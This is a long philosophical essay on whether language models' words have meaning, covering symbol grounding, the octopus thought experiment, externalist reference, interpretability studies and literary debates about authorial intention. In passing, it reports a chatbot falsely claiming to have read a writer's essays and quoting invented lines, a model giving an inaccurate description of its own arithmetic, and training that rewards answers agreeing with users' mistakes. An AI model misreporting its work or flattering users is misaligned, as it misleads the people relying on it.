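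There is some reason to connect understanding with conscious experience. When Searle compares the English questions with the Chinese ones, he notices a difference in his own experience, and without that experience it is not obvious what he is reporting. But Dennett accuses him of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia supports Dennett. Suppose I ask you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but your experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If your brain handled the sum properly, that experience seems to have had nothing to do with your getting it right. We also say that dogs and toddlers understand some words, generally without settling what they experience.

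Someone may still reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings. Whether a language model understands a poem then depends on whether it is conscious, and the Chinese room can't settle that, because we can't infer anything about what a machine might experience from a man's ignorance of Chinese. Anyone who follows Dilthey in requiring feeling has the same problem, because we can't conclude that a computer lacks feeling just because it works by formal rules.

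## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to the world

In Searle's thought experiment, he answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols to other symbols, never to an actual hamburger. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a general problem about computers, asking how their symbols could have meanings of their own rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Language models make the problem more pressing because most of what they learn comes from text. A model can write a good hamburger recipe without having seen or eaten a hamburger, which raises the question of whether its word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers at all.

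### The dictionary and the robot

Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words to look up. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that people escape this regress because they already know some words in another way, almost certainly by being able to pick out the things those words name. Definitions can then supply many of the rest, and the paper asks how small the starting vocabulary could be. Someone who knows "beef", "bread" and "between" can learn "hamburger" without ever coming across one. So a learner doesn't need contact with the referent of every word. The hard case is a learner who has no such contact for any word.

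Critics suggested to Searle that the remedy was to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts his reply that the computer inside the robot is still the Chinese room. The camera's signals reach the man in the room as further symbols, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. He might handle the signal from a camera pointed at a hamburger without knowing what was in front of it.

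That is true of the man, but the robot reply was about the symbols. With a camera attached, some of them would depend on whether a hamburger was there, whatever the man knew. A brain also receives its information in code, as electrical pulses from the eyes, nose and tongue. If that ruled out a connection with the world, people would not have one either.

Harnad's solution resembles the robot reply. He thought that symbols must rest on copies of how objects appear to the senses, and on representations of the features that members of a category share. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that this connects a word only to an image, without explaining what connects the image to the object. An inner picture of a hamburger, for example, resembles both a real hamburger and the plastic one in a restaurant window. So even for a robot, we still need to explain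 what makes its inner states about one thing and not another.

### The octopus

The best-known modern version of the problem is a thought experiment by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good enough at finding statistical patterns to learn to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

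The octopus manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it worked. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as the other islander used to when he received similar messages. She accepts the reply because she reads meaning into it. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail to help her, because it cannot connect words with things. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the same emergency.

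In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). Here *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use it to evoke, such as getting a listener to open the window. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Words also have conventional meanings that stay constant across uses, but Bender and Koller hold that these too must connect language to something outside it. A system that learns only to predict text receives expressions without the intents. They conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, and that more text would not help.

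Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on a public website, with no examples of what any program does, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on a great deal of English and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous and say that is their point, because the tasks are impossible without information that the training data lack.

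They also cite evidence from children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was looking at the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children but rather weak evidence about machines, because machines learn the grammar of a language from text alone, which no child seems able to do.

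Bender and Koller's octopus story combines a prediction with a claim of principle. They predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually fail to reply convincingly, because people always have new things to say and it could not memorise a reply to each. This prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. Bender and Koller could answer that developers trained those models on human feedback as well as text, but people's ratings are unlikely to have taught the models about catapults.

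The claim that a model cannot, in principle, learn meaning from text alone depends on defining meaning as a link to something outside language and on assuming that a system must learn that link from its data. It has never depended on models giving bad answers. Critics have rejected the definition, denied that a speaker has to learn the link, and argued that training supplies more than linguistic form. Researchers were divided even before chatbots became popular. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

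### A word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role, rather than from what it refers to. People have never perceived justice or a prime number, and seem to grasp both through their connections with other ideas. If meaning works this way, researchers cannot tell whether a model has it from the model's design, its training data or the fact that it predicts words. They have to look at how the model's internal states relate to one another.

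A model's use of the word "hamburger" meets this standard quite well. The model relates the word to beef, buns, grills and restaurants, and can work out that a customer who storms out over a burned hamburger probably didn't eat it. This is much more than the man in Searle's Chinese room knew about his symbols.

But a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests that a word's role does not determine what it refers to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" while referring to different substances. If Twin Earth's cattle also only looked like cows and belonged to an unrelated species, the two planets could still produce exactly the same text about hamburgers. A model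 trained on either planet's text would give the word "hamburger" the same role, but the hamburgers would come from different animals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that some mapping between a set of internal states and a set of things in the world is trivially easy to find, so a matching structure cannot be enough to make the states about those things. They allow that words like "and" and "therefore" may be exceptions, since these don't refer to anything and their role may be all the meaning they have.

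Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they think a word can have meaning without referring to anything, as "Harry Potter" does. A reader of poetry may also care more about a word's conceptual role than its referent. Blake's rose isn't any particular rose, and knowing botany wouldn't help Attridge and Staten settle their disagreement about whether the word suggests perfection. But someone ordering lunch needs "hamburger" to refer to a kind of food, and conceptual role doesn't explain how the word does that.

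### Reference inherited from other speakers

A speaker may not have to do much to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words. In the other, a student called Luke texts the sentence just after reading it in a very short article. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong.

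Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with externalism, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Speakers also defer to experts. If someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" still means beeches. In the octopus argument, a model's training text is bare form. On the externalist view, each word in that text has a history that can determine what it refers to, even if the model has no access to that history.

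"Hamburger" passes this test easily, because the people who wrote the training text had encountered hamburgers. The word's history also distinguishes Earth's hamburgers from Twin Earth's, which its conceptual role could not do. Its reference may be somewhat indeterminate, since a model learns from many communities at once, and in German a *Hamburger* is also a person from Hamburg. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

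However, if a word's history is enough for it to refer, the octopus's messages referred to coconuts all along, because it got the word "coconut" from islanders who had handled coconuts. This isn't absurd, but it shows how little the account establishes. Bender and Koller were asking what a system can learn, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask what its words refer to, and explicitly leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. They don't claim to have proved even that the words refer. A model's words inherit their reference only if the model belongs to the speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen's main evidence that it does is that it talks much as other members do.

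Luke may also have an intention to refer that the model lacks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that people can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Luke knows next to nothing about Peano, but he presumably intends to use the name for whoever others call Peano. Externalism shows that reference doesn't require knowledge, but not that it doesn't require intention. If it does, a model can refer only if it can have intentions, and the history of its words won't settle whether it can.

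Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer because chains of communication connect them to the people who wrote the training data. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the chains reach the model, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

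*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* gives a practical reason to think that words learned from text alone can refer to the world. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays for a literary agent, it told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Calling those statements false means treating them as having their ordinary meaning. The paper concludes that meaning requires little, and that a chatbot's sentences can have it through the conventions of English even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions.

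The philosopher Emma Borg takes a similar position in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025). She thinks we should treat a language model's sentences as meaningful because they are well-formed and appropriate sentences of a meaningful language, but that it is much trickier to treat the model as a partner in conversation. We normally assume that a partner is mostly trying to tell the truth, while a language model produces what is likely or convincing. On this view, the word "hamburger" in a model's output in effect gets its meaning from English speakers. This is derived intentionality, which hardly anyone denied to language models.

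### The library and the librarian

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like books and libraries, that pass on information without having beliefs, desires or intentions. A printed copy of a sentence has derivative meaning, which it gets from the basic meaning of the sentence the author first wrote.

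Models write sentences that nobody has written before, which is a difficulty for bibliotechnists because there may be no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simple program that picks single words according to how common they are. Each word might refer derivatively, but that would not give a string of them meaning as a whole. They argue that a language model also reproduces how people combine words, so bibliotechnists can explain how even long stretches of new text get derivative meaning.

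New names are harder to explain, and this is the "novel reference problem" of the paper's subtitle. Suppose a model invents a hamburger with pickled plums, calls it the Plumwich, and discusses how best to cook it. Nobody has used the word before, so the model can't have inherited its reference. A librarian who made up the name could give it a reference by deciding what it was for, but a library can't decide anything. A bibliotechnist might say that the name refers because the model's description does, since "hamburger", "pickled" and "plum" all have a history, or that it refers to nothing until a reader takes it up. The first answer seems good enough for the Plumwich, because the description specifies exactly what to cook. It would work less well for a name that the model kept using correctly after the description had turned out to be wrong, as people do with "Peano".

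### States that training ties to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a language model's internal states can be about things whether or not anyone interprets them. Such states would have original intentionality, rather than meaning borrowed from people. Their argument uses a theory of function from the philosophy of biology. A heart both makes noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Similarly, certain brain cells have the function of detecting edges, because evolution kept them for doing that. If such a cell responds when there is no edge, the response is an error even if nobody observes it.

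By this standard, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so, and if the system uses it for that purpose. A text-trained model can meet the first condition indirectly, as people often do. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it carry information they got from other people's words.

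The second condition is harder to meet. Initial training adjusts a model's state for "hamburger" because this makes "bun" or "fries" easier to predict. The training rewards only correct prediction of the next word, so the state has the function of helping to predict words, not of representing hamburgers accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback in post-training changes this. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second system learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the model to score well with that system. If the model writes that hamburgers are made of ham, raters mark it down because hamburgers are usually made of beef, so a fact about hamburgers helps to shape the model. From then on, when the model gets facts about hamburgers wrong, it fails at something it has the function of doing. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that in some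 limited domains, initial training alone may produce states with such functions.

This is the most ambitious of the replies, but the hamburger example exposes a weakness in it. Raters reward answers they believe or like, whether or not those answers are true. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* reports evidence that raters often prefer answers that support a user's mistake. If all the raters thought that hamburgers contained ham, training would push the model towards the same error. So perhaps the state's function is to track what raters will approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a function does not have to succeed every time, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. That explains how a state that tracks facts could sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't show that tracking facts, rather than approval, is the state's function. Their case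 is stronger where a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and coding, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not claim that models understand language or know what they mean. Grounding would still allow a model to be wrong about hamburgers in its own right, unlike a pattern in the sand. But edge-detecting cells meet the same standard, so a state can be about something in this sense without that thing meaning anything to the system the way a poem means something to a reader.

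### What researchers find inside models

*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's argument that the dispute is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should study a model's representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several such studies. In one, researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples of colour words paired with the red, green and blue values that computers use to produce those colours. The model could then give good values for colour words outside the examples. Other researchers compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that simple linear mappings could convert one kind of representation into the other, with a closer match in larger models. These results indicate that text preserves much of the structure of what it describes.

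Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further by changing a model's internal states. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features", each active only occasionally. They labelled a feature by looking at the texts in which it was active, traced which features led to a given word, and tested the result by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model.

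For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas were active during the intermediate steps. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Their study of rhyme is the most relevant to literature. The researchers asked the model for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. This suggests that the model, though it produces one word at a time, considered possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only at the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that led up to "habit".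 The features also affected the words in between, including "like". When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The substitute network copies the original imperfectly, and the published cases are those where the method worked. But one clear case is enough to show that predicting the next word can involve preparing for a word several places ahead.

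These features are not simply tied to English spelling. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared parts of the process were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one, although English still works as a kind of default.

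So language models have internal states that correspond to recognisable concepts, combine with one another, and affect what the models write. This strongly supports Piantadosi and Hill, who said that meaning would show up in the relations between internal states. It also counts against the view that language models only repeat familiar strings of words.

It is less clear what the "rabbit" feature is about. It might be about rabbits or about the word "rabbit", since a rhyme depends on a word's sound, not the animal. In one poem, inserting the feature produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that it covers more than a sound. But the researchers chose the label by looking at texts, and a model trained on Twin Earth, where the rabbits might belong to another species, would have the same feature and respond to the same interventions. An externalist would say that the word's history determines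 which planet's rabbits the feature is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière would need to know why training produced the feature, and suppressing it doesn't reveal that. Pavlick is right that only experiments can show what structure a model has, but the theories disagree about which structure or history makes a state about something, and no experiment on the model alone can settle that.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its explanation of why it read a poem in a certain way could be just as inaccurate.

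### Images and tools

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether the listener was satisfied. They also accepted that Java code might teach a model something about what programs do if the code included tests listing the right output for a given input, and if the developers had equipped the model to use those tests. Many current models learn from images, human feedback and the results of running code, so even if the octopus argument is sound, it doesn't apply to them as it stands.

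A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out the hamburger in a picture of a table. Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't, and they treated that failure as a sign of what it lacked. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model trained to predict recordings of everything that people sense and do, just as a language model predicts words. It would have much richer information about the world than any text contains, but it would still only be predicting recordings. Searle would say the recordings are just more symbols that the model doesn't understand, like the Chinese characters in his thought experiment. Pictures do add information that text leaves out, such as how thick a hamburger usually is, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think reference depends on whether anything in training rewards the model for being right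 about hamburgers.

Tools can supply such a reward. A model that writes a program and runs it receives the program's actual output, which was missing from Bender and Koller's Java example. If developers then train the model on the results, they select its internal states partly by what really happened, which largely removes the worry about raters' opinions. A result that appears only during a conversation has a weaker effect, because it does not change the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning from examples within a prompt might create a temporary function of the same kind.

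A chatbot's output can also affect things outside the computer. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes how the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled his children in one. A model with access to a delivery service could similarly order a hamburger. If a salad arrived, the model would have made a mistake about the food, not just about which words usually go together. Searle could still say, correctly, that a man working through the program by hand would place the order without knowing what he had ordered, but the restaurant would still receive an order for a hamburger.

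## Whether a text needs an author's intention to mean something

A restaurant can fill an order for a hamburger without asking whether the sender meant anything by it, but readers of poems usually do ask. Literary critics have long disagreed about whether a text means what its author intended, and some think a text without an author means nothing. If they are right, a poem or an essay by a language model might have no meaning, however well it reads.

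### The poem on the beach

In 1982 the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels attacked two opposing camps in their essay *Against Theory*. E. D. Hirsch held that a correct interpretation recovers what the author meant, while Paul de Man and his followers thought that the meaning of a text can never be determined. Knapp and Michaels thought both camps had made the same mistake of treating a text's meaning and its author's intention as separate things, which a theory could then connect or keep apart.

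*Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021) retells Knapp and Michaels's main example. You are walking along a beach and find marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of William Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". As you read, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind. Knapp and Michaels say there are only two kinds of explanation. Either an agent capable of intentions wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or a mechanical process such as erosion produced them. If you decide on erosion, they say, you will have to conclude that the marks "merely seem to resemble words", because without an author they are not language and mean nothing.

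Knapp and Michaels argue that a text's meaning is identical to its author's intention, whereas many critics hold the milder view that intention is one guide to meaning among several. On their view, telling critics to look for the author's intention is as pointless as telling them to ignore it, because anyone who reads a text is already asking what somebody meant. They even said that nothing was at stake in practice. Michaels has defended the position ever since, and Bewes uses that remark against him in *What if?*.

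Michaels argues in *Reply to Suther and Bewes* that the rules of English matter to a sentence's meaning only because the speaker was using English, so anyone who consults them is already asking about the speaker. This is his answer to the objection that the rules alone give a sentence its meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind. He also rejects the idea that a text means whatever it means to its readers. The speaker of a poem by Andrew Marvell promises a "vegetable love", which one reader hears as "growing affection" and another as "erotic cabbage". If each reader's response is the meaning, the two don't disagree, because there is nothing for either of them to be right about.

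Michaels treats intention as part of the act of writing, not as a private mental event that comes before it. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who points out that staring at your arm and willing it to move does nothing, and that moving it involves no extra act of willing. Likewise, a writer doesn't write a line and then attach a meaning to it. Writers can therefore mean things they haven't noticed. Ernest Hemingway may not have thought of himself as racist, but Michaels argues that he meant the racism in *To Have and Have Not*, because he deliberately made a black character inferior to show up a white one.

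### From the beach to the chatbot

Knapp and Michaels said that whether computers can speak depends entirely on whether they can have intentions, which is an empirical question. Siraganian applies this to the output of phones and bots, in reply to the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover. In *Robotica* (2018), Collins and Skover argued that the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution should cover what computers produce, from Google's search results to the answers of Amazon's assistant Alexa. They relied on reader-response criticism, a school of the 1970s that located meaning in the reader's experience. They reasoned that if people find Alexa's words meaningful, it doesn't matter that Alexa intends nothing. They also told the beach story, but with a peace symbol that the tide had left at a time of political unrest.

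Siraganian objects that replacing the poem with a symbol makes meaning without intention look more plausible than it is, because a simple shape could easily appear by chance and seems to belong to no particular language or speaker. She also argues that being useful to a listener is different from meaning something. Collins and Skover's reasoning implies that a program that spewed random words from dead languages would deserve protection as long as the average person enjoyed listening to it. In her view, Siri's answers can be useful, as any product can, without being language. She thought in 2021 that computers still had no intentions, and cited a 2019 article in which Dennett said that AI systems lacked goals of their own. That view needs newer evidence, but her claim that meaning requires intention does not depend on whether computers have intentions.

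The beach example also applies poorly to language models because much of the feeling that the marks aren't really words comes from how astonishing a coincidence a Wordsworth poem in the sand would be. A language model's English sentence is not a coincidence, since the model learned from text that English speakers wrote. Knapp and Michaels could still class the sentence as the product of a mechanical process, but their description of the marks on the beach as "accidental likenesses of language" would not fit it.

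### Texts that nobody intended

In *Against Confusion*, Hobbs (1988), who worked on how computers could interpret language, had the opposite intuition about the beach. He thought the marks were plainly words, since otherwise there would be nothing remarkable about them. But he didn't put much weight on anyone's intuition about such a far-fetched case, so he looked for ordinary examples.

*The New York Times* once meant to report that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft was carrying a message in the form of a plaque, but misprinted the word as "plague". Assuming this wasn't sabotage, nobody intended the sentence that appeared, yet readers have to understand it to find it funny.

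Hobbs's other machine example was a pocket calculator. He enters 1129.35 − 959.47 and it displays 169.88. If he copies this number onto his tax return and signs the form, he becomes legally responsible for it, so the display surely means something. But the calculator's designers never thought about this subtraction, and Hobbs thinks that saying the calculator had an intention would make the word "intention" trivial. This example is weaker than the misprint because the designers intended the display to show the answer to whatever the user entered, and a general intention can cover cases nobody has considered. A host who tells guests to help themselves to anything in the fridge has offered them the olives, even if the host forgot they were there.

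Hobbs accepts that some output has no meaning of its own. If a program strings English words together at random and a few lines look like poetry, he thinks reading them is like seeing a dog in a cloud. Nobody would believe an accusation just because such a program had printed it. A language model falls between this program and the calculator. Its words are far from random, but unlike a subtraction, a request for a poem has no single right answer.

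His last example comes from Japanese linked verse, in which three or four poets take turns to write 36 stanzas. A new stanza often changes how people read the one before it, including its setting, the sex of the person in it and even the senses of its words. So a typical stanza has the meaning its author intended and another that the next poet gave it. Knapp and Michaels could fairly reply that there are two intentions here, but they would then be conceding that a person can give a meaning to words that somebody else wrote.

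### Language as a system of differences

Another tradition starts with the language rather than the speaker. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures came out in 1916 after his death, divided a sign into a sound pattern and a concept, and held that the link between them is arbitrary. Nothing about the sound of "sheep" makes it suitable for sheep, and French uses *mouton* instead. Speakers still can't choose the link for themselves, since anyone who calls sheep "gloves" will be misunderstood.

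Saussure argued that a sign gets its value from how it differs from the other signs in its language. French uses *mouton* for both the sheep and its meat, while English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. "Sheep" and *mouton* therefore have different values, even when an English and a French farmer use them for the same animal. Saussure called the shared system *langue* and individual acts of speaking *parole*.

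In 1967 the French critic Roland Barthes announced the death of the author. He described a text as a space in which many writings, "none of them original, blend and clash", and said that readers bring them together. His contemporary Michel Foucault thought of the author as a role, the "author-function", that a society assigns to some texts.

Michaels replies that Barthes misdescribes what authors do. If meaning something is just part of writing it, then authors never imposed a meaning on their texts, and critics have nothing to liberate the texts from. This works better against Barthes's talk of liberation than against Saussure, who was describing what a language makes available to its speakers. But even a complete description of that would leave out what a speaker means on a particular occasion. A rival who tells you "You're looking better" may be hinting at how bad you looked before, while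 a friend may be trying to cheer you up. The words have the same value in English, but the two people have said different things. In a comment under Farrell's essay on Weatherby, a reader who studied at Bologna when the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco taught there recalls that structuralists ran into this problem themselves, because understanding even very simple sentences required a guess about what the speaker was trying to say.

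### Have language models settled the matter?

In 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published Knapp and Michaels, ran *Again Theory*, a forum on language, meaning and intent. Contributors included Siraganian and Hannes Bajohr, whose piece was titled "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, argued that language models bear out what Saussure, Barthes and Foucault had said. AI researchers had traditionally thought of intelligence as belonging to an individual mind, but language models succeeded by imitating a large body of writing. According to Underwood, this supports a social theory of meaning, on which meaning is collective rather than something individuals put into words.

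His main target is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote, which called modelling language without communicative intent "misdirected research effort". That judgement now looks as mistaken as the prediction about the octopus, but the models' success is weaker evidence about what meaning is. People meant something by everything in the training text, so its collective patterns could simply be traces of many individual intentions. The models' fluency doesn't refute Knapp and Michaels either, because their beach example already assumed fluent text, in the form of lines by Wordsworth.

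Underwood sees that Knapp and Michaels are not his real opponents. The 2021 paper treats meaning as separate from intention but dependent on it, whereas Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated, which he thinks brings them closer to Barthes. He also qualifies his own claim. If authors were as dead as Barthes said, predicting the next word should have been enough, and developers would not have needed to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Models work better once developers have trained them to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone else and not just as text to continue. Underwood compares this to Foucault's author-function. It also fits the lesson about simple sentences, because a system that has to respond to people does better if it can tell who is speaking and what they want.

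The fullest case for the structuralist view is Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025). *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Farrell, 2025) explains its central argument. A model records how tokens relate to one another, and this is enough to generate fluent language. Weatherby infers that language is generative first, and communicates or refers only second. He wants to abandon what he calls the "ladder of reference", the idea that words must ultimately connect to the world to mean anything. *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (Kirschenbaum, 2025) says that communicative intent likewise becomes a "second order property" of language in Weatherby's account, and criticises the book for generalising about all language from English and German examples.

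One of Weatherby's experiments shows the appeal and the limits of the approach. He asked a model about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a classic work of critical theory, and got a fairly accurate account, which he puts down to the huge amount written about it. When he asked about a colleague's book on critical theory and mathematics, the model kept generating the claim that mathematics is socially constructed, which isn't the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that the model was drawing on academic writing and far-right conspiracy theories, both of which link these topics. Answers like this may be a good way to learn which ideas go together in a culture, but Weatherby knew that this one was wrong only because he knew what his colleague had meant.

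### Remainder humanism

Weatherby calls his main target remainder humanism, the habit of defining the human as whatever machines cannot yet do. In an interview with Manley, he describes it as the claim that machines can do something, "but we can do it better or more truly". He compares this to the folk hero John Henry's race against a steam drill. Weatherby says that when ChatGPT began to write fluently, Bender retreated to the position that the essence of language is the speaker's intent, while the linguist Noam Chomsky insisted that language is really cognition. He thinks people on the other side of the debate make the same mistake.

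The charge is fair against anyone who redefines what is essentially human whenever a machine meets the old definition. It doesn't apply to Knapp and Michaels, who identified meaning with intention 40 years before ChatGPT. And a claim can be true even if someone adopted it under pressure.

Weatherby also distinguishes between people and machines. He uses "poetry" for what happens when language refers to itself more than to the world, and "poem" for poetry joined with an intention. On this view, a language model can write poetry, but only a person can write a poem. His position on whether a model's verses are a poem is therefore rather close to that of Knapp and Michaels.

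Farrell reads the book as saying that a model can no more have goals than the English language can. This comparison overlooks that a model has to select each next word, and that post-training pushes it towards the answers that people or programs reward. In *Computation and its Connotations*, Wolfendale finds a related tension between meaning as a fixed set of relations between the words of a finished message and other words, and meaning as the tendency of an unfinished message towards its completion. The comparison with English takes account only of the fixed relations. This doesn't show that models have intentions, but we can't rule them out just because languages have none.

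### Calculated and communicated meaning

Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, agrees that models produce meaning, but argues that it differs in kind from the meaning people communicate. The first models of the current design calculated meaning from the form of words alone. When people communicate, things also play a part, in fiction as much as in nonfiction, and Bunz draws on the literary critic Bill Brown and the philosopher Putnam to show this. Calculated and communicated sentences can look alike, but she says they sit "fundamentally differently in our world". She treats a model's writing as a new mode of production, with its own strengths and need for care.

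This avoids having to say either that a model's words are meaningless or that they are just like ours. But it is easier to accept as an account of how text is produced than of how it is read. Readers who have drunk from cups bring that experience to a chipped blue cup whether a novelist or a model mentions it. So when somebody reads calculated text, things can contribute to its meaning in at least some of the ways they contribute to communicated meaning. Bunz's description also fits models that learn from images or use tools less well than it fits the early models she discusses.

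### A poem about a shed

Suppose a man asks a language model for a short poem about his late father's shed. It writes eight lines about jars of screws and the smell of oil, ending with a tape measure that still slides back into its case when someone lets go. He likes the poem and sends it to his sister without saying that a model wrote it. She takes the ending to be about their father, who would open up for a moment and then withdraw, and it makes her cry. Her brother had thought the tape measure was just a nice detail. Did the poem mean what she found in it?

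Her brother intended a poem about a shed, and the model supplied the rest. But he also chose to send it, and people can mean something by words they did not write, as when they read Wordsworth at a funeral. He had not seen their father in the tape measure. If he had, and had sent the poem for that reason, he would have been in the same position as the next poet in Hobbs's linked verse.

The developers had even less to do with the tape measure. They presumably intended the model to write good poems on request, as a calculator's designers intend it to give right answers. The designers' general intention covers each number the calculator displays because arithmetic determines what that number should be, but nothing comparable determines how a poem about a shed should end.

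The writers whose work is in the training data meant a great deal by their lines about tools and fathers, and their habits explain why a tape sliding back into its case can suggest a man who withdraws. But none of them was writing about this father, and thousands of separate intentions don't make a shared one. Barthes's picture of many writings blending together describes their contribution well without giving the poem an author.

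The model is the hardest case to judge. Hobbs described 1980s programs that broke a goal into smaller goals until they reached an utterance. He thought it reasonable to call those goals intentions, though he knew that many people would object. Nobody wrote such goals into a language model, but Anthropic's researchers found one preparing a rhyme before it began the line. A model might also prepare an ending, but preparing the words "tape measure" would not be the same as using them to mean something about a father.

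Michaels takes from Anscombe the view that an intention is not a prior mental event. This makes the model harder to dismiss, because if people can mean something without such an event, lacking one can't disqualify a machine. Siraganian cites Anscombe's test for an intentional action: we can ask "Why?" and expect a reason, not just a cause. A model will readily produce a reason for the tape measure, but the reason might be made up, as it was when a model described the school method of addition after using a different one.

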